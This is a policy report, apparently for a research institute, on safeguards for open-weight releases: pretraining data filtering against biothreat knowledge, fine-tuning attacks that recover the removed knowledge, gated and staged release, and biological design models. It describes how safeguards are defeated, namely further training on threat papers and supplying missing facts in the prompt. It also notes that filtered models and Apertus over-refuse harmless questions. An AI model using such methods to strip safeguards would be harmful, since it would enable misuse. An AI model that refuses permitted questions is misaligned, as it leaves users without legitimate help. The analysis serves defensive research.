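Filtering lowered scores on the second test to about the level of guessing and did little harm to general ability. The filtered models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on multiple choice, perhaps because the remaining questions still contain clues. The unfiltered model did not know much either, since the team had trained it only until it could answer half of the standard WMDP questions.

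### Trying to put the knowledge back

The team then simulated an attack by training the models further on 24,453 papers about biological threats. This training went through the collection twice, taking 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and the team did not train them beyond that point.

For comparison, they applied two safeguards to finished models. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model that scramble its internal processing of dangerous text but not of other text. The second safeguard combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal calculations to provoke bad answers and trains against them. Both safeguards worked about as well as filtering when people only typed prompts, but filtering withstood further training more than ten times as long.

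Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change. This result may matter more to an institute than the deliberate attack, because companies and universities routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

This resistance is less impressive when measured by what it costs to overcome. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50. That estimate assumes an attacker would need at most 10,000 steps to recover the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to that point, so the true cost may be higher,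 but even $500 would be trivial for a serious attacker.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and collecting that text may be the harder part. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make and contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dangerous information itself to be harder to collect, though they say nobody understands well how much of it an attacker would need. Filtering therefore probably stops people who lack the technical skill or the texts, but not a well-organised group with both.

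### What a filtered model can still do

A model can use a fact it never learned if a user supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had read the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, none of the models withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

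O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for newer models that can search the web, read a hundred papers and combine what they find, because much of their value comes from doing work that the user could not.

The team also trained the models on false information about biological threats, on the theory that it would be harder to correct than gaps in their knowledge. This didn't help, and some models scored higher on the real questions afterwards, possibly because the false documents had taught them the subject's vocabulary.

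The experiment tested one size of model on one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The models were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The team says a better attack might succeed sooner. Several companies say they also filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it removed, how much, and how it checked the result. The team did publish its own code and models, so *Deep Ignorance* is more useful to an institute than its modest scale suggests.

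### Follow-up studies

Two later studies used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Medicine is convenient because small models can learn some of it, and because it is closely related to biology, which the models should still know.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two ways of filtering out medical content. One removes whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and the other removes only the medical words and phrases. Both had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with whole documents removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The model with only the medical words and phrases removed did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth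 of the compute. It also did slightly worse on biology questions, but not on questions about other subjects.

An institute that removes whole documents from its training data should test whether the model refuses too many harmless questions. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with only medical tokens removed learned this well and refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The Apertus models already refuse too many harmless requests, so a filter that made this worse would be a serious drawback.

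Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, wanted to know whether a developer could do more with the removed documents than throw them away. Martin Jaggi is also one of the three leads of Apertus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights so that the model became worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical text. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for models of about 1 billion parameters:

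| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical tokens only | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, but by only 3 in the smallest models, so it may be more useful in larger models. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

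The figure for ordinary filtering is much more worrying, because 0.10 million tokens is about the length of one novel. Differences in what each team measured help explain why this is so far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical papers, which a model can probably get much better at by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the content. The studies also used models of different sizes and covered different subjects. The follow-up studies therefore support the claim that filtering beats unlearning, but they give no reliable figure for how long the protection lasts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a model as large as Apertus 70B.

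### When an institute can use a filter

An institute has to filter training text before pretraining, so filtering does little for a project that continues from an existing model. Apertus 1.5, for example, started from the weights of version 1.0 and inherited whatever that model had learned. Xu and colleagues list toxic language and personal data among the things they remove from the training text, but not hazardous science.

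O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, which had filtered toxic and harmful text in general out of the training data. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

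Language is another obstacle for the Swiss consortium. The example terms that O'Brien and colleagues published are in English, and a list like this would miss much of the same material in the other languages in Apertus's training text. An institute would have to translate the list and test the classifier in each major language, or accept that the filter will miss some of this material.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing hacking material

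Moonshot AI tried something similar to limit hacking ability, but the effect was much smaller. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a summary of the announcement, that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot increased post-training. Moonshot noticed this and traced it to security material in the text used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks.

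Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
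| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, but they lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. That argument is about marginal risk, and it depends on an in-house test that outsiders cannot repeat. A model that exploits four out of five recent flaws is dangerous whatever DeepSeek has published.

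O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the text from the start of training, while Moonshot began with a model that had already finished pretraining and could exploit a third of the flaws. The two cases are therefore not a fair test of the same method. A stricter filter applied earlier might have had more effect.

Still, filtering will probably work less well for hacking. A question about which mutation made a virus spread through the air has a specific answer that appears in a few papers, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to work it out. Exploiting a software flaw takes mostly general skills, such as reading code, guessing where it fails, testing the guess and persisting after errors. A model learns these skills from ordinary programming material, so removing all the relevant material would leave it unable to program.

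Moonshot also gave the model the source code in its test. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract in the prompt for some of their questions, and filtering gave no protection there either. Real attackers can often supply the code too, because much software is open source.

Making a biological weapon takes planning and troubleshooting as well as facts, and a model that reasons well could help with the planning and troubleshooting even if the filter worked perfectly. An institute should therefore describe filtering as removing particular knowledge, and test separately for skills such as long-term planning and tool use.

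### What filtering costs honest researchers

A biology filter most affects people who study infectious diseases. The example terms that O'Brien and colleagues published include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "virological surveillance". The filter flags a document only if it contains more than one such term, but many papers on vaccines or public health contain several. The classifier then lets some of these papers through, along with a little more dangerous text.

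These researchers can work around the gap as an attacker would, by putting the relevant papers in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on a collection from their own field. A university group that already has the papers could do this for the price of a few textbooks. Filtering therefore hinders research less than it first seems to, but only because it is also less secure. The researchers it hinders most are those who have no technical help and just want to ask the model about a virus.

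Another approach is to make two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and give the complete model to trusted users. The complete model needs as much protection as an unfiltered one.

The most useful release for research on safeguards contains filtered and unfiltered models that are otherwise alike. EleutherAI published both, along with intermediate checkpoints for most of them. This was reasonable because even the unfiltered models were weaker than others that anyone could download. If an institute with a leading model did the same, it would defeat the purpose of its filter.

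Filtering also conflicts with full openness. An institute can publish the text it used, but publishing the removed documents would give an attacker a ready-made training set. O'Brien and colleagues withheld those documents and published the code. Someone could recreate much of the set by running a similar filter on public web text, so withholding it adds some work for an attacker but is not a strong barrier.

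Keeping the details of data filtering secret is also risky. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, points out that the same filter can remove any information that a developer or government dislikes. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence every model others train on it without their knowledge. An institute that shares filtered data should at least say which subjects it removed, how much text that was and how often the filter was wrong, since these details wouldn't help an attacker much.

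### Keeping the weights or approving each researcher

Offering a model only through an interface gives an institute the most control. It can screen requests, block users and correct faults for everyone at once. If it has filtered the model's training data, it can also let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. But the institute must pay for servers and staff for as long as people use the model, and outsiders lose the research uses that are the main reason for releasing weights.

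Giving the weights only to approved researchers can fail to contain them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced the four models, of 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights for non-commercial research to people whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks volunteers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted the licence.

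The approval process could have been careful and still failed, because a single leak is enough. If each of *n* recipients has the same small chance *p* of leaking the files, and they act independently, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 1,000 recipients and about 2% with 20. Requiring approval can therefore protect a model that a few known laboratories need, but not one that a whole field wants to use. Marking each copy so that the institute can identify the source of a leak would discourage some people from leaking, but it would not recover the leaked files.

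An institute can reduce the risk by letting approved researchers run experiments on its own machines. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, lets scientists read and change the internal values of large models running on shared servers. This preserves much of the research value without giving anyone the weights. However, researchers must wait for machine time, and people who want to build a product or work offline gain nothing. Any approval scheme also takes staff time and tends to favour applicants from well-known universities.

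### What the Apertus gate achieves

The Apertus consortium uses a lighter check, requiring users to fill in a form accepting the use policy. It also requires the form for checkpoints from the separate stages of post-training. The consortium therefore has a record of who agreed and a way to contact those who deploy the models.

The contact list may be the more valuable of the two. At least five companies were running the 70-billion-parameter model for customers in September 2026. If the consortium found a serious fault, it could alert each company directly, which could lead to a correction for everyone who uses the model through their services. With an ungated release, it would have to rely on the right people reading an announcement.

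The access form does very little against deliberate misuse. Someone with bad intentions can tick the box, use a throwaway email address, or get a copy from someone who has already downloaded the model. People who use the model through a company's service never see the form. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people can misuse released models at scale. The other responses they list are safety training, a channel for data-protection requests and outside testing before release. None of these can stop someone who has the weights and is prepared to alter them.

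The form places a correspondingly small burden on honest researchers. They lose a few minutes and some privacy, and automated software needs a login before it can download the files. A working contact list seems worth this burden, provided that the institute uses it to send updates and doesn't present the form as a security measure.

### Staged and delayed release

A staged release makes sense if the institute can learn something between stages that might change its mind. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the best-known attempt. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers to study how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of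 misuse.

The nine months gave researchers time to build detectors but didn't keep the capability from the public. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The lack of observed misuse is only weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary, because propagandists may not have been interested yet and nobody could see how people used the models privately.

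An institute that trains a family of models can release the smaller ones first, but this helps only if they have enough of the ability that could be misused to reveal a problem. Scores on difficult tasks can stay near zero in small models and rise sharply in large ones, so a few months without apparent misuse of an 8-billion-parameter model may be weak evidence that the 70-billion-parameter version is safe to release.

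An institute can also offer the finished model through an interface before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, publishing the weights 12 days later. That is enough time for outsiders to find obvious faults, but not to study misuse seriously. Testers with only the interface also can't examine how the model behaves after further training, which is the main danger of releasing weights. An institute learns more by giving a few trusted testers the weights during this period.

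A longer delay can reduce the added risk if other developers publish comparable models in the meantime, or if defenders use the time to repair software. But institutes' models already trail the best open-weight ones, so few people may want a model after another six months, and doctoral students can't wait indefinitely to publish their work.

The institute should announce at the start what it is waiting for and the date by which it expects an answer. Otherwise, researchers who have planned their work around the weights can't tell whether the release is delayed or has been refused.

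## Releasing models of proteins and genomes

An institute that releases a language model can usually argue that it adds little marginal risk because people can already download stronger models. Developers of protein and genome models often can't argue this, because universities and non-profit institutes build many of the most capable ones. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and universities produced the vast majority of those with a known developer. Companies made more of the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable, but that group includes general-purpose chatbots, and outsiders know little about the models that drug companies keep in-house.

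The models are also small. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so a laboratory with one good GPU can run them. The largest version of the protein model ESMC has 6 billion parameters, according to Biohub's *ESMC 600M*. A model of that size takes up about 12 gigabytes.

Refusal training makes little sense for models of proteins and genomes. A chatbot can refuse a request because the user has to describe it in words, but a protein model takes in one molecule and returns another, so the user never has to state a purpose. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that safety rules written for language models therefore fit these tools badly. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that some of the tools could also advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible, whereas the main worry about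 chatbots is that they help people with little skill. The laboratory trial with novices therefore provides little evidence about these tools, whose most likely users are trained biologists.

So far this is mostly a concern about future models. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, describes biological models as limited in their ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Somebody would also have to make and test a computer design in a laboratory before it could have any effect.

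### What the models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape from the chain. A design model works in the opposite direction: the researcher specifies a target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell, and the model generates a new protein that should attach to it. RFdiffusion3, from the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle, begins with randomly placed atoms and adjusts their positions in many small steps until they form a plausible protein. Researchers then make the best candidates and check whether they attach to the target.

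A genome model treats DNA as a text written in four letters. It learns to predict the next letter, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and can then do two useful things. It can judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities of the two versions:

score = log P(sequence with the mutation) − log P(original sequence)

A very negative score suggests that the mutation is harmful, since evolution has rarely kept changes like it. The model can also write DNA by continuing a sequence that the user supplies. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how the developers of Evo, an early genome model, tested this ability by giving Evo parts of well-known microbial genes to complete.

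Models of proteins and genomes can both help with medicine. A better understanding of which changes make a protein or genome work could, in principle, also help someone who wants to cause harm, and the model would work the same for that person as for a medical researcher.

### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit in Palo Alto, developed Evo 2 with NVIDIA and researchers from three Californian universities. It released the model in February 2025, and Nature published the paper in March 2026. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two main versions, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA and one with 40 billion trained on 9.3 trillion. Both can process a million letters at once, which is longer than the genomes of some simple bacteria.

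Training the larger version took about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice as much as pretraining Olmo 3 32B. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that the training used more than 2,000 H100 chips for several months. The training data came from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants, animals and people, and from DNA collected from whole communities of microbes.

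The team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. It had made the same choice for the first Evo model.

**Outside advice.** After the first Evo appeared, a group of biosecurity and health-policy specialists warned that a wide range of people could use open biological models in ways the developers had not expected. The Arc team then worked with these critics on the exclusion and the safety tests for Evo 2. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory also helped. Consulting critics before release is good practice for any institute, but Hernandez-Boussard is also an author of the Evo 2 paper, so this was closer to collaboration than to independent review.

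**The tests.** The developers checked in three ways whether the exclusion had worked. They started with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct next letter)

A model that assigns equal probability to each of the four letters of DNA has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts the letters better has a lower perplexity. Evo 2 had a high perplexity on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, so it had not learned to predict them well.

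The developers then compared Evo 2's scores for mutations with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. For proteins from viruses that infect people, they found no correlation. For bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models, which suggests that the gap is specific to the excluded viruses.

Finally, they tried to make the model produce proteins from dangerous human viruses, and the results were effectively random.

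These tests are better than those most biology developers report, because they cover both prediction and design and include a comparison with subjects the model should handle well. The developers acknowledged that the exclusion has limits, and other researchers have since questioned how durable it is. Arc's launch announcement claimed more than the tests can support when it said the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens.

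The exclusion also makes Evo 2 of little use to someone studying mutations in influenza. Because the team excluded the viruses of all eukaryotes, the same is true for many viral diseases of crops and livestock.

Arc published the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the full training dataset, OpenGenome2. Brixi and colleagues give the usual scientific reasons for full openness. Publishing the data also lets outsiders check what the team left out of it.

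By March 2026, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face and the dataset more than 48,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. Arc also lists studies by other groups that used the model. One estimated how variants near a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease affect a person's risk. Another tested the model on mutations in farm animals. A third used Evo 2 to train a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside the cell. This cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500, which matters to laboratories that cannot easily run a 40-billion-parameter model.

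Evo 2 can also design working genomes. Arc's researchers tested 285 phage genomes designed with the model, and 16 multiplied and stopped the growth of the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that resist antibiotics. A success rate of under 6% is impressive for a complete genome, even one with only 11 genes. These results also mean that institutes can no longer justify releasing genome models by assuming that the models' designs won't work.

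### RFdiffusion and ESM

The Institute for Protein Design, which the Nobel laureate David Baker directs, has released several generations of its design software. Baker Lab's *RF diffusion now free and open source* (2023) announced that companies as well as non-profits could use the first RFdiffusion for free. The institute released RFdiffusion3 in December 2025, with weights and training code. Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) describes it as ten times faster than RFdiffusion2 and able to design proteins that interact with DNA, small molecules and other proteins. Laboratories can use the training code to add their own data and adapt the model to new problems. The announcement mentions no risk assessment or excluded data, though the institute may have considered misuse without saying so there.

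The ESM protein models began at Meta, which published ESM-2. Members of the team then founded the company EvolutionaryScale, which kept its largest ESM3 model closed and published the weights of a smaller one. The company excluded certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from the smaller model's training data. Biohub, the non-profit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, later recruited the team, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026). Alex Rives, formerly EvolutionaryScale's chief scientist, is now Biohub's head of science.

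In May 2026 Biohub (2026) announced ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts structures and can help design new proteins. Its researchers designed proteins to bind to five targets important in cancer and immune disease. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the small designed proteins bound to their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies. Biohub says that finding a single candidate for preclinical work normally takes three to four years, while the computer search took days. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because a protein that binds in a test still needs much more work before it can become a drug candidate.

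Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes how a safety team assessed every part of the release, compared it with existing open models and tested whether it would help with tasks relevant to misuse. Biohub then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It also runs the models on a free website, where software detects and restricts work on controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for wider access.

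The website's filter doesn't cover downloaded copies, so the decision to publish has to rest on the risk assessment.

| Release | What is public | Precautions described |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Weights, code and training data | Excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, then tested the effect |
| RFdiffusion3 | Weights and training code | None in the announcement |
| ESMC and ESMFold2 | Weights and source code | Risk assessment and misuse tests; filters on the website only |

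A decision about one base model can affect many models built on it. Epoch AI's database includes 253 models fine-tuned from an existing model, and 58 of them started from a version of ESM-2. If the developer of such a base model excludes dangerous data or finds a problem before release, dozens of small laboratories benefit without repeating the work.

### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. It used language models to discard the irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. Researchers reviewed the 72 notable models more closely and checked every safeguard that the survey reports. The results differ greatly between large general-purpose language models and everything else:

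| Group | Models with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| 72 notable models | 35% |
| Leading general-purpose language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The last row represents about 17 models, and only about six of those had dangerous sequences filtered out of their training data. Only 2.5% of all models had formal risk assessments. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov had earlier found safeguards in fewer than 3% of about 360 models. The share with safeguards has barely changed since then, although the two surveys cover different sets of models.

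The survey may miss some precautions. It counts a laboratory that discussed misuse but didn't write about it as having done nothing, and the manual check was better suited to removing false reports than to finding overlooked ones. More importantly, many of the models probably don't need safeguards. For example, a model that predicts whether a possible drug will dissolve is unlikely to help anyone start an epidemic.

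The Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more useful for finding the models that matter. Its researchers collected 1,131 tools in eight categories and narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced. They gave each of these a score based on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were Red, meaning high concern, and 15 were Amber, meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

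The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the index and reports that 61.5% of the high-concern tools (eight of 13) are fully open. These are small numbers for a field with more than a thousand tools. The researchers also deliberately chose advanced tools, so the 23% rated Red can't be assumed to hold for the whole field. The index helps decide which tools deserve closer testing, and a Red rating doesn't show that a tool would work for an attacker.

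RAND is turning the index into a regularly updated public website. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk and suggest precautions after developers enter the model's characteristics and how they intend to release it. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. It could still be a good first check for a small laboratory with no biosecurity staff.

Both groups keep sensitive details from the general public. Epoch AI removed the safeguard information from its public database and shares it on request, and RAND will limit its detailed assessments to trusted government users. An institute can do the same by publishing the subjects it tested and its general conclusions, and giving the details only to people who need them.

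### Commitments by protein designers

In March 2024 a group of protein designers, including Baker, published voluntary commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. Signatories promised to identify and reduce the risks of their work and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Brixi and colleagues cite the commitments as a reason for assessing Evo 2 before its release.

The commitments come from people who understand the models, and scientists can follow them without waiting for a law. But signatories judge their own compliance, and nobody else is bound. Epoch AI's database begins six months after the commitments appeared, and few of the models in it have a documented risk assessment. Most of their developers probably never signed, so this is better evidence of the commitments' reach than of whether signatories keep them.

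### Managed access

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants developers to consider options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* proposes combining technical protections built into a tool with managed access, which gives different users different levels of access. A developer could publish a general model and let approved laboratories use a more specialised version on the developer's servers. Biohub uses a modest form of managed access by letting users apply for wider access on its website.

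Like any approval scheme, managed access works best when few people need the full weights, since each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

### Controlling the most dangerous data

Regulators of language models often use training compute to decide which models need attention. GovAI says it is an open question how much compute determines what biological tools can do. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does. If so, a small model trained on unusually informative data could be more worrying than a much larger one trained on ordinary sequences.

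Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the Evo 2 preprint, and other biosecurity researchers have proposed tiers for biological data, similar to the safety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open. Researchers would need approval for the small share that could most help a model learn dangerous abilities, and they might have to analyse it on secure computers. This would cover future models without requiring an institute to restrict every model it trains.

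Guerra told Axios that open material from universities and research institutes is more worrying than material from companies, because companies already keep much of their data and many of their tools secret for commercial reasons.

Published data is much harder to control than new data. Tiers could also slow the response to an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and developers began designing vaccines from it within days. A review that delayed such a publication by a month could do serious harm. The proposal is therefore strongest if the restricted tiers are narrow and public health agencies can get exemptions quickly.

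### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory needs physical DNA to test a genetic design, and usually orders it from a specialised company. Many of these companies compare each order with sequences of concern and check who the customer is. A human reviews suspicious orders and can ask about their purpose or refuse them.

Screening orders doesn't depend on which model produced the design or whether anyone has altered that model, so it is especially valuable for released weights. It also affects few honest scientists, because most orders are harmless. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the risk as a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, and screening acts at the manufacturing stage.

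Not every supplier has to screen orders, and screening software needs regular updates as design models improve. An institute can help by ordering only from companies that screen and by letting those companies test their software against its models before release. It should still run its own tests, because it can't control which suppliers other users of its models will order from.

### What restrictions cost

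Supporters of openness reply that restrictions will slow work on vaccines and drugs. Vaccine developers have to study dangerous viruses, and antidote developers have to study toxins, so the filters most likely to stop an attacker also stop them. In 2025, researchers including Baker reported using RFdiffusion to design proteins that protected mice from snake toxins. A tool that blocked all work on toxins would have prevented this. In describing its own filters, Biohub acknowledges that there are many legitimate reasons to model these proteins.

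The burden would probably fall hardest on poorer institutions, many of which are in countries where infectious diseases and snakebites kill the most people. Reviewers in California may never have heard of a laboratory in Nairobi, which may have no one to handle the paperwork. Poorer institutions are also less able to train a replacement for a model they can't get. Baker argues that discovery speeds up "when researchers from São Paulo to Nairobi can download the same code we use".

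There is little evidence on how much access restrictions delay research. The wait of a few days for the AlphaFold 3 weights was an inconvenience but hardly a barrier to research. Being refused is much worse than waiting, and developers rarely publish how many applications they reject or where the rejected applicants work. An institute that requires applications should publish both.

Hosted models can help poorer laboratories, many of which lack a GPU that can run the larger models. But a scientist who depends on a website needs a good internet connection and gives up the other advantages of a download.

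The drawbacks of restricting weights also depend on which models an institute restricts. RAND found no need for immediate action on about half of even the most advanced tools in its index, so requiring approval for every biological model would burden many researchers for little benefit. For most protein tools, a short risk assessment followed by an open release seems reasonable. The case for withholding weights is strongest for the few models that perform well on tasks closely connected to dangerous pathogens. For those models, the institute could give public health laboratories in poorer countries priority and help them apply for access.

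## Publishing, supporting, correcting and withdrawing a model

An institute that releases a model has to make sure that outside users can run it correctly and report problems. It should do most of this before the upload, because people start using a new model almost at once. The Swiss web agency Liip reports in *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* that it had Apertus 1.5 answering questions on a public website one day after the release.

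A sensible order is:

1. Freeze the release candidate. Record a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for every file, including the settings files.
2. Run automated compatibility checks on exactly those files.
3. Let outside engineers try them on their own machines.
4. Write the model card, the page that explains how to run the model and where it fails.
5. Upload the weights and checkpoints in a safe file format.
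6. Give each version a permanent tag.
7. Announce the release.
8. Name a contact for reports, and make sure somebody reads them.

If a test leads to a change, even in a settings file, the institute has a new release candidate and should repeat the checks.

### What the tests of Apertus 1.5 found

The Apertus team ran about 65 automated checks on each release candidate. These covered prompt format, image and audio input, tool calls, and whether the model's reasoning stayed separate from its answer. Some checks looked for degeneration, in which a model starts repeating itself. Users of version 1.0 had complained about this, mainly in long conversations that switched between languages, but benchmarks had not detected it, so Xu and colleagues added an automatic measure of repetition. When a new candidate did worse at something, they compared the models from every post-training stage on the same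 prompts to find where the problem began.

A month before the release, roughly 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried the weights. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that the 70-billion-parameter model sometimes invented the result of a tool call. Normally, a model that needs a web search writes a request and stops until other software has run the search and returned the result. A faulty settings file let this model keep writing after its request, so it made up a result. A user could easily have mistaken the invented result for a real one. The team corrected the file, and OnPrem.ai confirmed that the new settings worked in the release candidate.

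The Swiss hosting company Infomaniak contributed software for processing images and audio on GPUs. Apertus converts each image or recording into a series of codes before the model reads it. To convert several at once, the software padded the shorter ones with zeros. The Apertus team reviewed the software and found that these zeros changed the codes, so the model could have received a different version of an image depending on what else was in the batch. The software now converts each item separately.

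OnPrem.ai also tested quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Using 8 bits per number made almost no difference to the results. Using 4 bits in some layers of the 8-billion-parameter model produced invalid numbers, but a mixture of 8 and 4 bits shrank the 70-billion-parameter model to 49 gibibytes, small enough for a single 96-gigabyte GPU. Users will compress a large model whether or not the institute helps them, so it's worth finding out before release which methods break it.

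These outside tests cost the consortium little compared with training, and they found problems that its own tests had missed. But they mostly checked whether the model worked on other people's systems, not whether its answers were good.

### Publishing the known faults

The technical report describes the remaining faults in unusual detail. These are some of them:

| Fault | Likely cause, according to the developers |
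|---|---|
| The models sometimes name another provider as their maker, especially in less widely used languages | Text written by other AI models in the training data |
| Thinking mode, in which the model reasons before answering, does not work with tool calls | No training conversation combined the two |
| The models draw boxes around objects in images too loosely, costing about 17 points on one family of tests | Training on pairs of better and worse answers |
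| The 8-billion-parameter model often makes one tool call when the user needs several | Not given |

Version 1.0 did not produce answers that named another company as its developer. The team checked the post-training data for version 1.5 and found nothing that gave the model another provider's identity. Earlier research has shown that a model can pick up such an identity from another model's answers even after developers remove every mention of it, so searching the data for company names would probably not have prevented this. Xu and colleagues call it an open problem.

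Early users had much less information. When Swiss AI released the model on 24 July 2026, the limitations section of its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, warned only that answers might be inaccurate, illogical or biased. The instructions said that tool calls would not work in thinking mode, but the card said the benchmark results and technical report would follow "in the coming weeks". The report came out in October, after companies had been using the model for more than two months.

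Because a long report takes time to write, an institute could publish half a page on release day listing the faults it has already found, the languages it tested and the uses it advises against. It could date each later addition so that users can see what has changed.

### Files, versions and hosts

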